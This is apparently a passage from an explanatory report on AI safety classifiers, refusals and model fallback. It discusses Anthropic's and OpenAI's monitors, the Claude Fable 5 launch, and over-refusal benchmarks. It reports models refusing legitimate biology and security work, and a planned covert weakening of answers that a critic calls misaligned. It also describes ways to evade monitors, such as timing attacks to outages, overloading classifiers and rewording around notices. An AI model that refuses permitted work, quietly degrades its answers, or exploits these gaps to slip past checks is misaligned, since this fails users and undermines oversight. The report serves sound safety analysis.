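A service can also delay answers for only some users. If OpenAI suspects a user of breaking its policies, it may hold back the stream while it runs extra checks, then either start the answer or show none of it. This spares most people the wait, but it depends on suspecting the right people. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice about such a check doesn't by itself mean they have broken a rule. If the student's answer never arrives, the page suggests asking again with a narrower scope.

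### What the first version cost

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are named after their constitution, a set of rules that defines permitted and forbidden content. A language model turns these rules into training examples, so Anthropic can cover a new threat by editing the rules and retraining the classifiers. The 2025 system used two classifiers, one that checked the prompt and one that checked the answer without the prompt.

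Its prototype was hard to defeat but refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then trained a version that used less computation, on rules about chemical weapons alone. It blocked over 95% of test attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7%.

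The 0.38% amounts to about 19 conversations, so the true figure could plausibly be between 0.2% and 0.6%. The low rate also depends on the narrow subject the rules covered. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they put the false positive rate at about 1.74%.

### Reading the answer with its question

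A classifier that receives only the answer can't tell whether "Yes, but double the second ingredient" is harmless advice about a cake or dangerous advice about explosives. It can also lack the context that makes an answer less alarming. A list of poisoning symptoms looks worrying on its own, but much less so when it answers a parent whose child has swallowed a berry.

For this reason Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an *exchange classifier*. It scores the prompt, then scores the answer in small batches as the model writes it, always together with the prompt. Storing the work already done on the prompt keeps the amount of computation manageable. Two further designs followed, and paid testers spent weeks trying to defeat each one. The last column shows the share of real traffic that each system refused.

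| System | Compute cost (first row = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A weakness counts as serious here if an attack gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in the exchange classifier, which alone is little evidence of improvement, because at the older system's rate they would have found only about 4 in the same number of queries. The three newer systems together had 8 in about 993,000 queries, less than half the older system's rate, and that difference is less likely to be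 due to luck.

Some of the improvement may have causes other than context. The exchange classifier is a larger model than the old answer classifier, so it would probably have done better even without seeing the prompt. The testers' questions and payments also changed between rounds. Still, the exchange classifier refused about half as much real traffic as the older pair and let fewer attacks through, as one would expect if context helps it both recognize harmless exchanges and catch attacks.

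Monitoring can also extend beyond a single exchange. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it widened the context that its monitors examine for accounts it considers high risk.

### The 2026 cascade

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the two classifiers it replaced, so the version that Anthropic published in January 2026 works in two stages.

The first is a *linear probe*, which multiplies the model's internal activations by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's open Gemma models: a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, over 20,000 times as many. But a probe works only for the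 model it was built on, and only someone with access to that model's internals can build one.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the second stage, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, both in log odds. If the final score passes a second threshold, the system refuses.

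Cunningham and colleagues measured how often this happens by running the system for a month on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a *shadow deployment*, in which it scored exchanges without acting on them. Of every million exchanges, the probe sent about 55,000 to the second stage, and the system would have refused about 500. More than 99% of the exchanges the probe flagged would therefore have continued without a refusal.

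Some evidence suggests that the two stages make different mistakes, which a cascade needs them to do. On a set of recorded attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's scores than two ordinary classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two ordinary classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best mixing weights on the same data they used for the comparison, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well. However, a second stage cannot catch attacks that the first stage misses, because it never receives them.

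In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to all the forbidden questions. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because paid testers had found no complete universal jailbreak for the previous cascade either, and experts outside the bounty programme later found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

The 3.5 in the table means that the system uses 3.5% as much compute as the older pair of classifiers, not that it adds 3.5% to the compute needed to run the model. Anthropic puts the added compute at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic. That is consistent with the 23.7% added by the older pair, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%.

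### Escalating to a better classifier

Anthropic compares the second stage to asking a manager, but this stage is another model, not a person. That is probably the most important feature of the design for anyone deciding where to put human reviewers. At the service with 10 million exchanges a day, reviewing everything the probe flagged would mean 550,000 cases a day, or about 5,700 shifts. The second classifier reduces this to 5,000 cases, or about 52 shifts, and even those are hardly worth reviewing when the only consequence is a blocked reply.

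With this arrangement, a false flag at the first stage also uses only a little computing time instead of causing a refused reply. In the earlier two-classifier cascade, Cunningham and colleagues could therefore set the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks, though this meant rechecking about 10% of traffic.

### What a 0.05% refusal rate means

Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system refused, whether harmful or not. The two quantities are related by

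refusal rate = *b* × recall + (1 − *b*) × false positive rate,

where *b* is the base rate. Suppose the system refuses 5,000 of 10 million exchanges and 1,000 of those are real attacks. The false positive rate is then about 0.04%, not 0.05%. When harm is rare, the refusal rate is effectively a ceiling on the false positive rate, so Anthropic's wording doesn't exaggerate how well the system treats harmless requests.

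But a refusal rate doesn't show how many of the refusals were correct. All 5,000 could be mistakes, or none. The rate can also change even if the classifier stays the same, because a group of attackers arrives or gives up. To find the false positive rate, someone has to label a sample of the refused exchanges.

An average over all traffic also hides differences between subjects. If 1% of exchanges concern chemistry or biology and every refusal falls on those, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% means the system refuses 5% of them. The actual share of refusals that fall on these subjects isn't public, but Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised false positives more noticeably on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The student asking about the toxin should therefore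 expect a higher chance of refusal than the average suggests.

Anthropic also calls the new rate an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The 0.38% came from a sample of 5,000 conversations from one period, under rules about chemical weapons, while the new rate came from a month of traffic to a different model under broader rules. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of real traffic, which makes the drop about 32%. The final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it, and its clearest advantage over them is that it costs less to run.

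### OpenAI's layered monitors

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the same pairing of topic classifier and safety reasoner that OpenAI uses for Astra. Anthropic's probe checks for signs of harm, whereas OpenAI's topic classifier checks only the subject of the exchange. A topic is easier to recognise than an intention, so the classifier should miss less, but it must also pass many innocent questions to the safety reasoner.

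OpenAI's other check, introduced with GPT-5.6 in July 2026, pauses a suspicious answer. It runs on the two larger models of the family, and OpenAI trains a separate version for each. Sharma and colleagues note that their own system can't reverse a decision to stop. A paused answer can resume, so a false alarm delays the user by only a few moments, and OpenAI can let the check pause answers on weaker suspicion.

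OpenAI published recall for the two-tier system on difficult test cases, some from real traffic and some synthetic:

| | Prompt | Answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If "overall" counts cases caught by either the prompt check or the answer check, the two checks tend to miss the same cases. If their mistakes were independent, together they would catch about 98.7% of the biology cases and 94.9% of the cybersecurity cases. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt appears to add less than one percentage point to checking the answer alone. OpenAI gives no false positive rate with these figures, so they aren't enough to judge whether the thresholds are well chosen.

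Outside testing of OpenAI's system had less favourable results than Anthropic's testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, and the institute expected to find more. Its testers could read the safety reasoner's reasoning and see the classifiers' verdicts live, which real attackers can't do, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI's design is weaker than Anthropic's.

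OpenAI's real-time path also runs without human review. When an account reaches a set level of risk, it first gets a deeper automatic review, and people review it only in certain cases.

### When the classifier breaks down

A system can't check an answer when its classifier crashes or takes so long that the system stops waiting for it. The system *fails open* if it then lets content through unchecked, and *fails closed* if it blocks everything until the check works again.

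The way a service streams text partly determines what the user receives if a scan stalls. If the service holds text in a buffer until it has been scanned, the user gets nothing, but if it sends text while the scan runs, the user gets everything. A developer who wants the opposite behavior has to build it.

Suppose the classifier goes down for an hour at the service with 10 million daily exchanges, 100 of them harmful. About 417,000 exchanges pass in that hour, and the classifier would have caught about 4 harmful ones. If a wrongly blocked reply costs $0.50 and a miss costs $1,000, failing closed (blocking every reply) costs about $208,000, and failing open (letting every reply through) costs about $4,000. Failing closed becomes cheaper only when a miss costs more than about $52,000. This supports failing open for insults, where a miss costs little, and failing closed for nerve agents, where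 a miss could cost far more.

However, the calculation assumes that attackers don't notice the outage. If they do, they will save their requests for it. If they can also cause an outage by overloading the classifier, failing open gives them a way around every other safeguard. For the most dangerous subjects, this seems a strong reason to fail closed even when failing open is better on average.

If only the second classifier in a cascade is down, the system can compromise by blocking the 5.5% of exchanges that the probe flags and letting the rest through. That would block about 23,000 replies in the hour, at a cost of around $11,500. Provided the probe flags nearly everything harmful, this is cheaper than failing open once a miss costs more than about $3,000. The system could instead send the flagged exchanges to a weaker model, as Anthropic does when a classifier flags a request to Fable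 5. The probe is less likely to be down than the second classifier because it runs as part of the same computation as the model.

Silent failures are worse, because neither policy takes effect if the system doesn't detect the failure. During Anthropic's 2025 testing, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the content correctly, but a bug let up to 128 more tokens, roughly 100 words, reach the user after the flag. Cunningham and colleagues found similar bugs in later rounds and conclude that companies need to test the whole path from prompt to screen, not just the classifier. Two simple precautions are to keep testing the live system with requests it should block and to watch the escalation rate. If the probe normally escalates 5.5% of traffic and one morning escalates only 1%, a fault is the most likely explanation.

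## When should a system rewrite or replace an answer instead of blocking it?

A block withholds the whole answer, even when only one sentence of it is harmful. A service can instead cut out the harmful part, have the model write the answer again, train the model to leave out dangerous details in the first place, or pass the request to a weaker model. These options usually do less harm to an innocent user than a block does, but the user may not notice that the answer was altered, as they always would with a block.

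### Cutting out part of the answer

Redaction works best when the harmful part is a separate item that software can find reliably, such as a card number or a home address. The user gets the rest of the answer, with a mark such as "[address removed]" in place of the removed text. The service must check the text before showing it, because a stream that shows every token at once may reveal half the address before the system recognises it.

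Advice is harder to cut because its parts depend on each other. Suppose a chatbot writes "take one tablet every six hours, and never more than four a day". A filter that removes maximum doses, because they could help someone plan an overdose, would leave an instruction with no upper limit. The sentence would still read smoothly, so a patient would have no reason to suspect a cut. Marking the cut visibly would help, but blocking the answer is safer if the cut changes what the reader should do.

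### Asking the model to try again

With *regeneration*, the system discards the flagged draft and resends the request to the model with the objection, for example "answer without naming the private person". The user gets a complete answer that reads well, but has to wait for the second draft.

Rewriting suits problems that the model can fix without changing the point of the answer, such as an insult or an unnecessary name. If the objection is to the request itself, the model can only refuse or answer a slightly different question. A user who never saw the first draft may mistake the rewrite for a full answer.

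Repeated drafts also give the classifier more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an attacker can make the model write a harmful draft every time, and the classifier independently catches each one with 95% probability. If the system blocks the request at the first flag, 5% of these attacks succeed. If it allows up to five drafts, about 23% do, because the service retries on the attacker's behalf. The feedback should make later drafts safer than this example assumes, but it also reveals what triggers the classifier, so the next draft may drop the suspicious words and keep the dangerous content. Allowing one retry before blocking seems a reasonable limit.

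A system can also rewrite the request before the model answers it. In February 2024, Google's Gemini reportedly added ethnic descriptions to users' prompts to make its pictures of people more diverse. People who asked for German soldiers from 1943 got Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms, and Google apologised and paused Gemini's generation of images of people. Users caught the mistake within days because it was visible in the pictures, but a rewritten prompt can change a text answer just as much without the answer looking odd.

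### Training the model to give part of an answer

In August 2025, OpenAI published *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper on the training method it used for GPT-5. Earlier training taught models to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse. That works badly for the student asking about the toxin, whose intent is unclear but who could safely get a general answer.

The newer method judges the answer instead of the user. During training, each answer gets a score for helpfulness and a score for safety, and the model's reward is the product of the two. With invented scores, a detailed protocol might get 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A bare refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, for the same reward. General advice on storing proteins, with a suggestion to ask the university's safety office about the rest, might get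 0.6 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety. Its reward would be 0.6, so training pushes the model towards that kind of answer. OpenAI reported that the method made answers safer and more helpful, with the largest safety gains on dual-use questions, whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses, and that the remaining failures were less severe.

The user gets a partial answer in the model's own words. If the model explains what it left out, a student, for example, can ask a supervisor for the missing step. If it doesn't, the answer may look complete, because no classifier notice or refusal category shows that something is missing. OpenAI also can't correct a mistake without retraining the model. Someone can also piece together the details from many general answers, which is one reason to keep separate checks on the account.

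### Passing the request to a weaker model

Fallback sends the same question to a weaker model. This reduces harm only if the danger comes from the stronger model's extra ability.

The cost rule from earlier shows when fallback is worth using. In the example of the blocked reply, a wrongful block cost $0.50 and a miss cost $1,000, so the service should block above a 0.05% chance of harm. Now suppose that a weaker answer costs an innocent user $0.10, and that the weaker model's answer to a harmful request does $10 of damage. If *p* is the chance that the request is harmful, the expected costs are:

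| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Allow | 1,000*p* |
| Fall back | 0.10(1 − *p*) + 10*p* |
| Block | 0.50(1 − *p*) |

Fallback is cheapest at probabilities between about 0.01% and 3.8%. The service can use it for many suspicious requests that it would otherwise have blocked, which helps innocent users. But the service should also start intervening at a fifth of the earlier probability, so more harmless requests will get a weaker answer. If the weaker model's answer would do the full $1,000 of damage, fallback is never the best choice, because it worsens the answers to harmless requests without preventing any damage.

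### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, alongside Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of approved users. Fable's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for *distillation*, which means training one model on another's output. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions.

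Anthropic made these classifiers broad on purpose. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons, but it was no longer sure that this was enough, partly because well-resourced groups might use the model for risky research. It therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. It later explained that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The table above follows the same reasoning, which is that a company can tolerate more classifier errors when it can offer a decent second-best answer.

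Requests about developing frontier AI models got different treatment. In the original system card, Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would keep answering them itself, but less effectively, and that users would not see any sign of this. The software developer Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. It listed three methods:

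- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- A steering vector is a pattern of numbers that the system adds to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in some direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights, which a service can switch on for selected requests.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This estimate is separate from the 0.05% refusal rate of its January 2026 cascade. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, around 30% of their requests would get weakened answers. Large AI companies probably send far more than average, so their share would be lower, but weakened answers were not rare for the people the safeguards targeted.

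The stated aim was to avoid speeding up other AI developers who might lack comparable safeguards. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson also cited national security, saying the company did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their chips. The article describes the hidden safeguard as a switch to a less capable model, but the original card specifically ruled this out.

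Researchers objected within hours. On 10 June, Anthropic apologised, called its choice "the wrong tradeoff", and promised that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 like the others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) now describes the visible fallback and no longer gives the 0.03% figure.

### The argument for hiding a safeguard

Anthropic defended its original choice of a hidden safeguard by arguing that users can probe a visible one, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). The company said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

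The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a notice shows an attacker exactly which wordings trigger the classifier. The attacker can reword a request until the notice stops appearing, and then knows that the answer comes from the full model. To prevent this, the company has to widen the classifier until it also catches nearby wordings, most of which come from innocent people. Without a notice, the attacker has to judge from an answer's quality whether it came from the full model. For advice on training a large model, that could take an expensive experiment.

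This is a real advantage. Anthropic now suggests that users edit a message before retrying it, which is also how an attacker would search for a gap. But the hidden safeguard was probably easier to detect than this argument implies. Competitors knew to look for it because Anthropic had announced it. They could have given Fable 5 engineering problems they had already solved and checked whether it did worse than an older model.

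Intervening without telling users also removes the easiest way to find mistakes, which is for users to report them. A writer at Understanding AI was able to report the "What is protein?" downgrade because a notice disclosed it. Without such notices, hardly anyone would complain, so outsiders couldn't check the claim of "very few false positives". Anthropic could have labelled samples itself, but it would have lost the user reports.

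The greater harm may be to people whose queries never trigger the safeguard. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction itself, but argued that every strange answer about machine learning would now look like possible sabotage. If people worry about this in 3% of queries, that is worse than a visible switch in 0.3% of them. These numbers are illustrative, and the point doesn't depend on their exact values.

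In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called a model that gets less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned". He asked why Anthropic hadn't simply used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests. Anthropic did so two days later. Lambert welcomed the change but said it didn't fully repair the broken trust.

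Mowshowitz fairly replies to the strongest versions of this complaint that every AI company already weakens some answers invisibly through training. The safe partial answers that OpenAI trains for can have this effect. But such training applies to everyone, so outside testers can measure it. Fable's hidden safeguard deliberately weakened answers to particular requests and presented them as the model's normal effort. It would also have spoiled outside tests of the model's ability to do AI research, since nobody could have told the weakened answers from the rest.

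Some critics objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy, and a visible notice addresses only the secrecy. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power.

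A company that doesn't want attackers to learn what triggers its safeguards has more honest options than secretly giving a worse answer. It can disclose that a switch happened without naming the rule that caused it. It can also act later, against the whole account, when the attacker can no longer tell which request led to the action. Mowshowitz suggests removing people from Fable, banning accounts or admitting only approved users. These options also produce false positives, but the user at least knows that something happened.

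### How often harmless requests fell back

Reports from individual users show that Fable's classifiers made mistakes, but not how often. Goldman reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month before the launch, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Mowshowitz couldn't ask Fable about its own system card, but had no other trouble with the classifiers.

Benchmarks give better numbers because they put the same questions to every model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected results from testers who ran into the safeguards:

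| Test | Share refused or sent to Opus | Fable 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | About 8% of tasks | 64.9, with Opus's answers included |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% of questions | 53% |
| GPQA Diamond, run by Vals AI | Not reported | 93.2% with fallback, 55.6% with refusals counted as failures |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% of tasks | 22.8% on tasks Fable did alone, 17.6% on the others |

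On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures moved Fable from second place to 94th. If Opus answered the diverted questions about as accurately as Fable answered the rest, the drop in score means that the classifiers stopped about 40% of the questions. On the broader Vals Index, the same change lowered the overall score only from 75.1% to 74.9%. People who use Fable for law or finance might therefore never notice the safeguard, even though it makes the model nearly useless to a chemist.

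The Agents' Last Exam results call for more caution because the tasks that fell back were different from those that didn't, and may have been harder or easier. If the two groups in the table covered all the tasks, the reported overall pass rate of 22.0% would fit a fallback share of about 15%, not 35%. The scores may therefore come from different sets of tasks.

Fallback also makes it unclear what a score measures. The score reflects two models if it includes Opus's answers, and it reflects what a developer gets without setting up a fallback if refusals count as failures. Neither method shows what Fable could do with its classifiers off. The switch to Opus was also not always obvious to the testers, because the coding tool Claude Code recorded it in a separate log event instead of in the answer.

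Nearly all of these interventions were false positives in the ordinary sense, since answering an exam question harms nobody. But many weren't classifier errors, because Anthropic had designed the classifier to catch most biology. Better training data can fix a classifier that misapplies its rules, but if the rules are too broad, someone has to decide to narrow them.

The most detailed breakdown by subject comes from a web page, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. Its test used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard academic benchmark, and Fable's safeguards blocked 43 of them. They blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The page is weak evidence on its own because it is unsigned and has only 15 questions per subject, but its biology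 results agree with those of Vals AI, which found refusals on nearly 100% of biology questions. The results differ on cybersecurity, where Vals AI also found almost total refusal but there were no refusals on the 15 MMLU questions. This may be because textbook questions about security look less dangerous than practical tasks.

None of this gives the false positive rate in everyday use, because only Anthropic and its contractors could draw a random sample of real flagged requests.

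### What changed after the suspension

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

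Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so this is an odd use of fallback under the cost rule above. The switch protects little here unless Opus's own safeguards stop the request.

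Anthropic's justification is what it calls a *safety margin*. It sets the classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that a small bypass reaches only material within that margin. Anthropic believes the Amazon technique got no further than the margin. A wide margin gives the company time to respond to an attack before it reaches anything dangerous, but it also means that innocent users' requests trigger the classifiers every day. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging more often.

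One outside measurement suggests that this cost was large for some work. In Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, the company behind the APEX benchmarks compared Fable before and after its return:

| Task | June launch | After the return |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging from live system data | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Software integration | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Professional services work by agents | 43.6% | 43.3% |

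The pattern is consistent with a classifier that mistakes debugging for hacking, but Mercor published no count of fallbacks, so this cause is an inference. Across the two software tasks, Fable's average fell by about 11 points, and Opus 4.8 scored about 20 points below the original Fable. If fallback explains the whole drop and Opus did as well on the diverted tasks as on the others, then about half of the software tasks went to Opus. That share is possible, but it is high enough that another change in the model or the test setup could have contributed.

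In August, rewritten rules cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, mostly because the classifier now lets through everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Anthropic didn't publish the number of fallbacks before or after, and some of the drop could come from missed attacks. The company says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it gives no recall figure. Toxicology remains on the restricted list, so the student's question would probably still go to a weaker model.

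On 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The article repeats the 85% figure for biology, which probably refers to the August update rather than a second cut. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. False positives can therefore lead a company to lose customers as well as receive complaints.

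### The current rules

Fallback has since spread beyond Fable. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* covers two newer Opus models, and the destination now depends on both the subject and the model:

| Flagged subject | Fable models | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
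| Frontier model development | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Opus 5 can serve as the fallback for biology because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable at long research projects. The differences between the columns fit this reasoning well, since a model gets stricter checks only in the subjects where it can do more damage than the model below it.

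When automatic switching is on, a flagged request moves the conversation to a weaker model, and it stays there until the user changes it back. One false positive can lower the quality of many later answers, and a user who misses the notice may blame Claude for the drop. Users can turn off switching, but the classifiers still run. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

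Developers using the API have to request fallback; otherwise, the user gets a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, they can accept the recommended model or name up to three of their own. After a switch, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. If the switch happens partway through a streamed answer, the weaker model continues from the stronger model's text. The user doesn't have to start again, but the weaker model receives part of the stronger model's answer to a request that the classifier has just flagged as too dangerous.

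The API response always names the model that answered. At launch, when a streamed answer switched models before its first word, no separate event marked the change, and developers had to check the usage record (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic has since added a marker at the start of such answers, but it goes to the developer's software, and a person using an app built on Claude will see it only if the developer displays it.

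At launch, Anthropic charged nothing for a request that a classifier blocked before any output. To disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, it now charges if the classifier for biology, frontier model development or reasoning extraction blocked the request. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked question with a 20,000-token paper attached would cost 20 cents. Sending it 10,000 times would cost $2,000, so the charge may discourage crude automated attacks while barely affecting most users.

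Anthropic justifies charging for refusals in these categories by their low false positive rates, which is surprising for biology after the problems at launch. The August update partly explains the low rates, and Anthropic's definition of a false positive may explain the rest. Anthropic counts a false positive when a classifier triggers on content its rules don't cover, but the rules do cover dual-use toxicology. If the billing figures use the same definition, a toxicologist who asks a harmless question about antidotes can be refused and charged, with the refusal recorded as correct.

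## What do wrongful blocks and missed harms cost?

The cost rule from earlier needs estimates of the damage done by a wrongful action and by a missed harm. The estimates used so far were invented, and real ones are hard to find. The best substitutes are benchmarks that count wrongful refusals and a few well-documented cases in which a filter obstructed someone or did too little to prevent harm.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

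An *over-refusal benchmark* measures how often models refuse requests that look dangerous but aren't. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 prompts about protein design, in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set describe the same task and differ only in the target. In one set, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a human growth factor receptor, a protein from tuberculosis bacteria, or a staphylococcus toxin that the US government controls. All three could be ordinary research, since a protein that binds to a toxin may be the start of an antidote.

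In May 2026, 19 models each received every prompt five times. Amazon Nova Pro refused under 1% of the prompts, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 refused about 95%. The prompts are split equally among three risk levels, so Kimi must have refused at least 85% of the benign ones. In a separate test, Kimi refused all 15 plainly harmful requests, so that test alone would have made it look excellent. Nova Pro refused only about 9% of the same requests.

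Weidener and colleagues prefer *Youden's J*, the share of dual-use prompts a model refuses minus the share of benign prompts it refuses. A model that refuses every prompt or none scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's score was 65% lower than its predecessors', with no improvement on the dual-use prompts, so it probably refused more of the benign ones than they did.

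A model scores higher on J when it refuses the dual-use prompts, even though they also describe legitimate research. A scientist working on an antitoxin would call those refusals mistakes. J measures whether a model can tell dangerous subjects from safe ones, but not whether it refuses the right people.

Anthropic's models cited safety policy in 99.8% of their refusals. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the models use a few standard refusal templates instead of reasoning about each case. If they are right, Anthropic could fix many of these refusals by adjusting a filter. Until it does, the refusals will disrupt automated research, where one refused step stops every step after it. If each of ten steps had an independent 5% chance of refusal, about 40% of runs would fail.

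One might expect a model that refuses more to be safer. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested this on 21 open models and found almost no relationship (a correlation of −0.03). Some of their results:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
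| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

As described earlier, raising a single classifier's threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Models also differ in how well they separate harmful requests from harmless ones, which is why Airavata does worse than Qwen on both counts. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a company has made its model safer. The models tested are mostly small, and some are several years old. The figures for unsafe answers also varied considerably with the language model that graded them, though the refusal figures were more stable.

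### Whose requests the filters stop

Averages like these matter less to a user than the false positive rate for people who do the same work or write in the same way. For example, Fable 5's false positives mostly affected biologists and chemists. Security staff have a similar problem because they use the same words as the attackers they are trying to stop.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,390 real prompts from a competition in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them overall, including 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about *system hardening* (closing off ways into a system). They refused no requests to read ordinary logs.

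The model refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the rest. Telling the model that the work was authorised also seemed to increase refusals. It refused 21.8% of prompts when students mentioned their role and 11.6% when they didn't. Students might have mentioned their role more often for sensitive tasks, so Campbell and colleagues removed the mention from the same prompts, and the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

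The study has some weaknesses. The models date from 2024, and the count of refusals includes vague answers as well as flat denials. The published rates imply that only about 120 prompts contained the suspicious words and about 140 mentioned authorisation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the prompts and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%, so the severity of the problem varied by model. Still, the result about authorisation makes some sense, because attackers also claim to be security researchers, and a model that has seen many such attempts may learn to treat the claim as a warning sign.

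The evidence on dialect is older and comes mostly from social media. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Part of the cause was how people had labelled the training data. Annotators called fewer tweets offensive when the researchers told them a tweet's likely dialect. *How AI Fails* (2025) tested a toxicity model and found more false positives for African American English at every threshold, so changing the threshold wouldn't have removed the gap.

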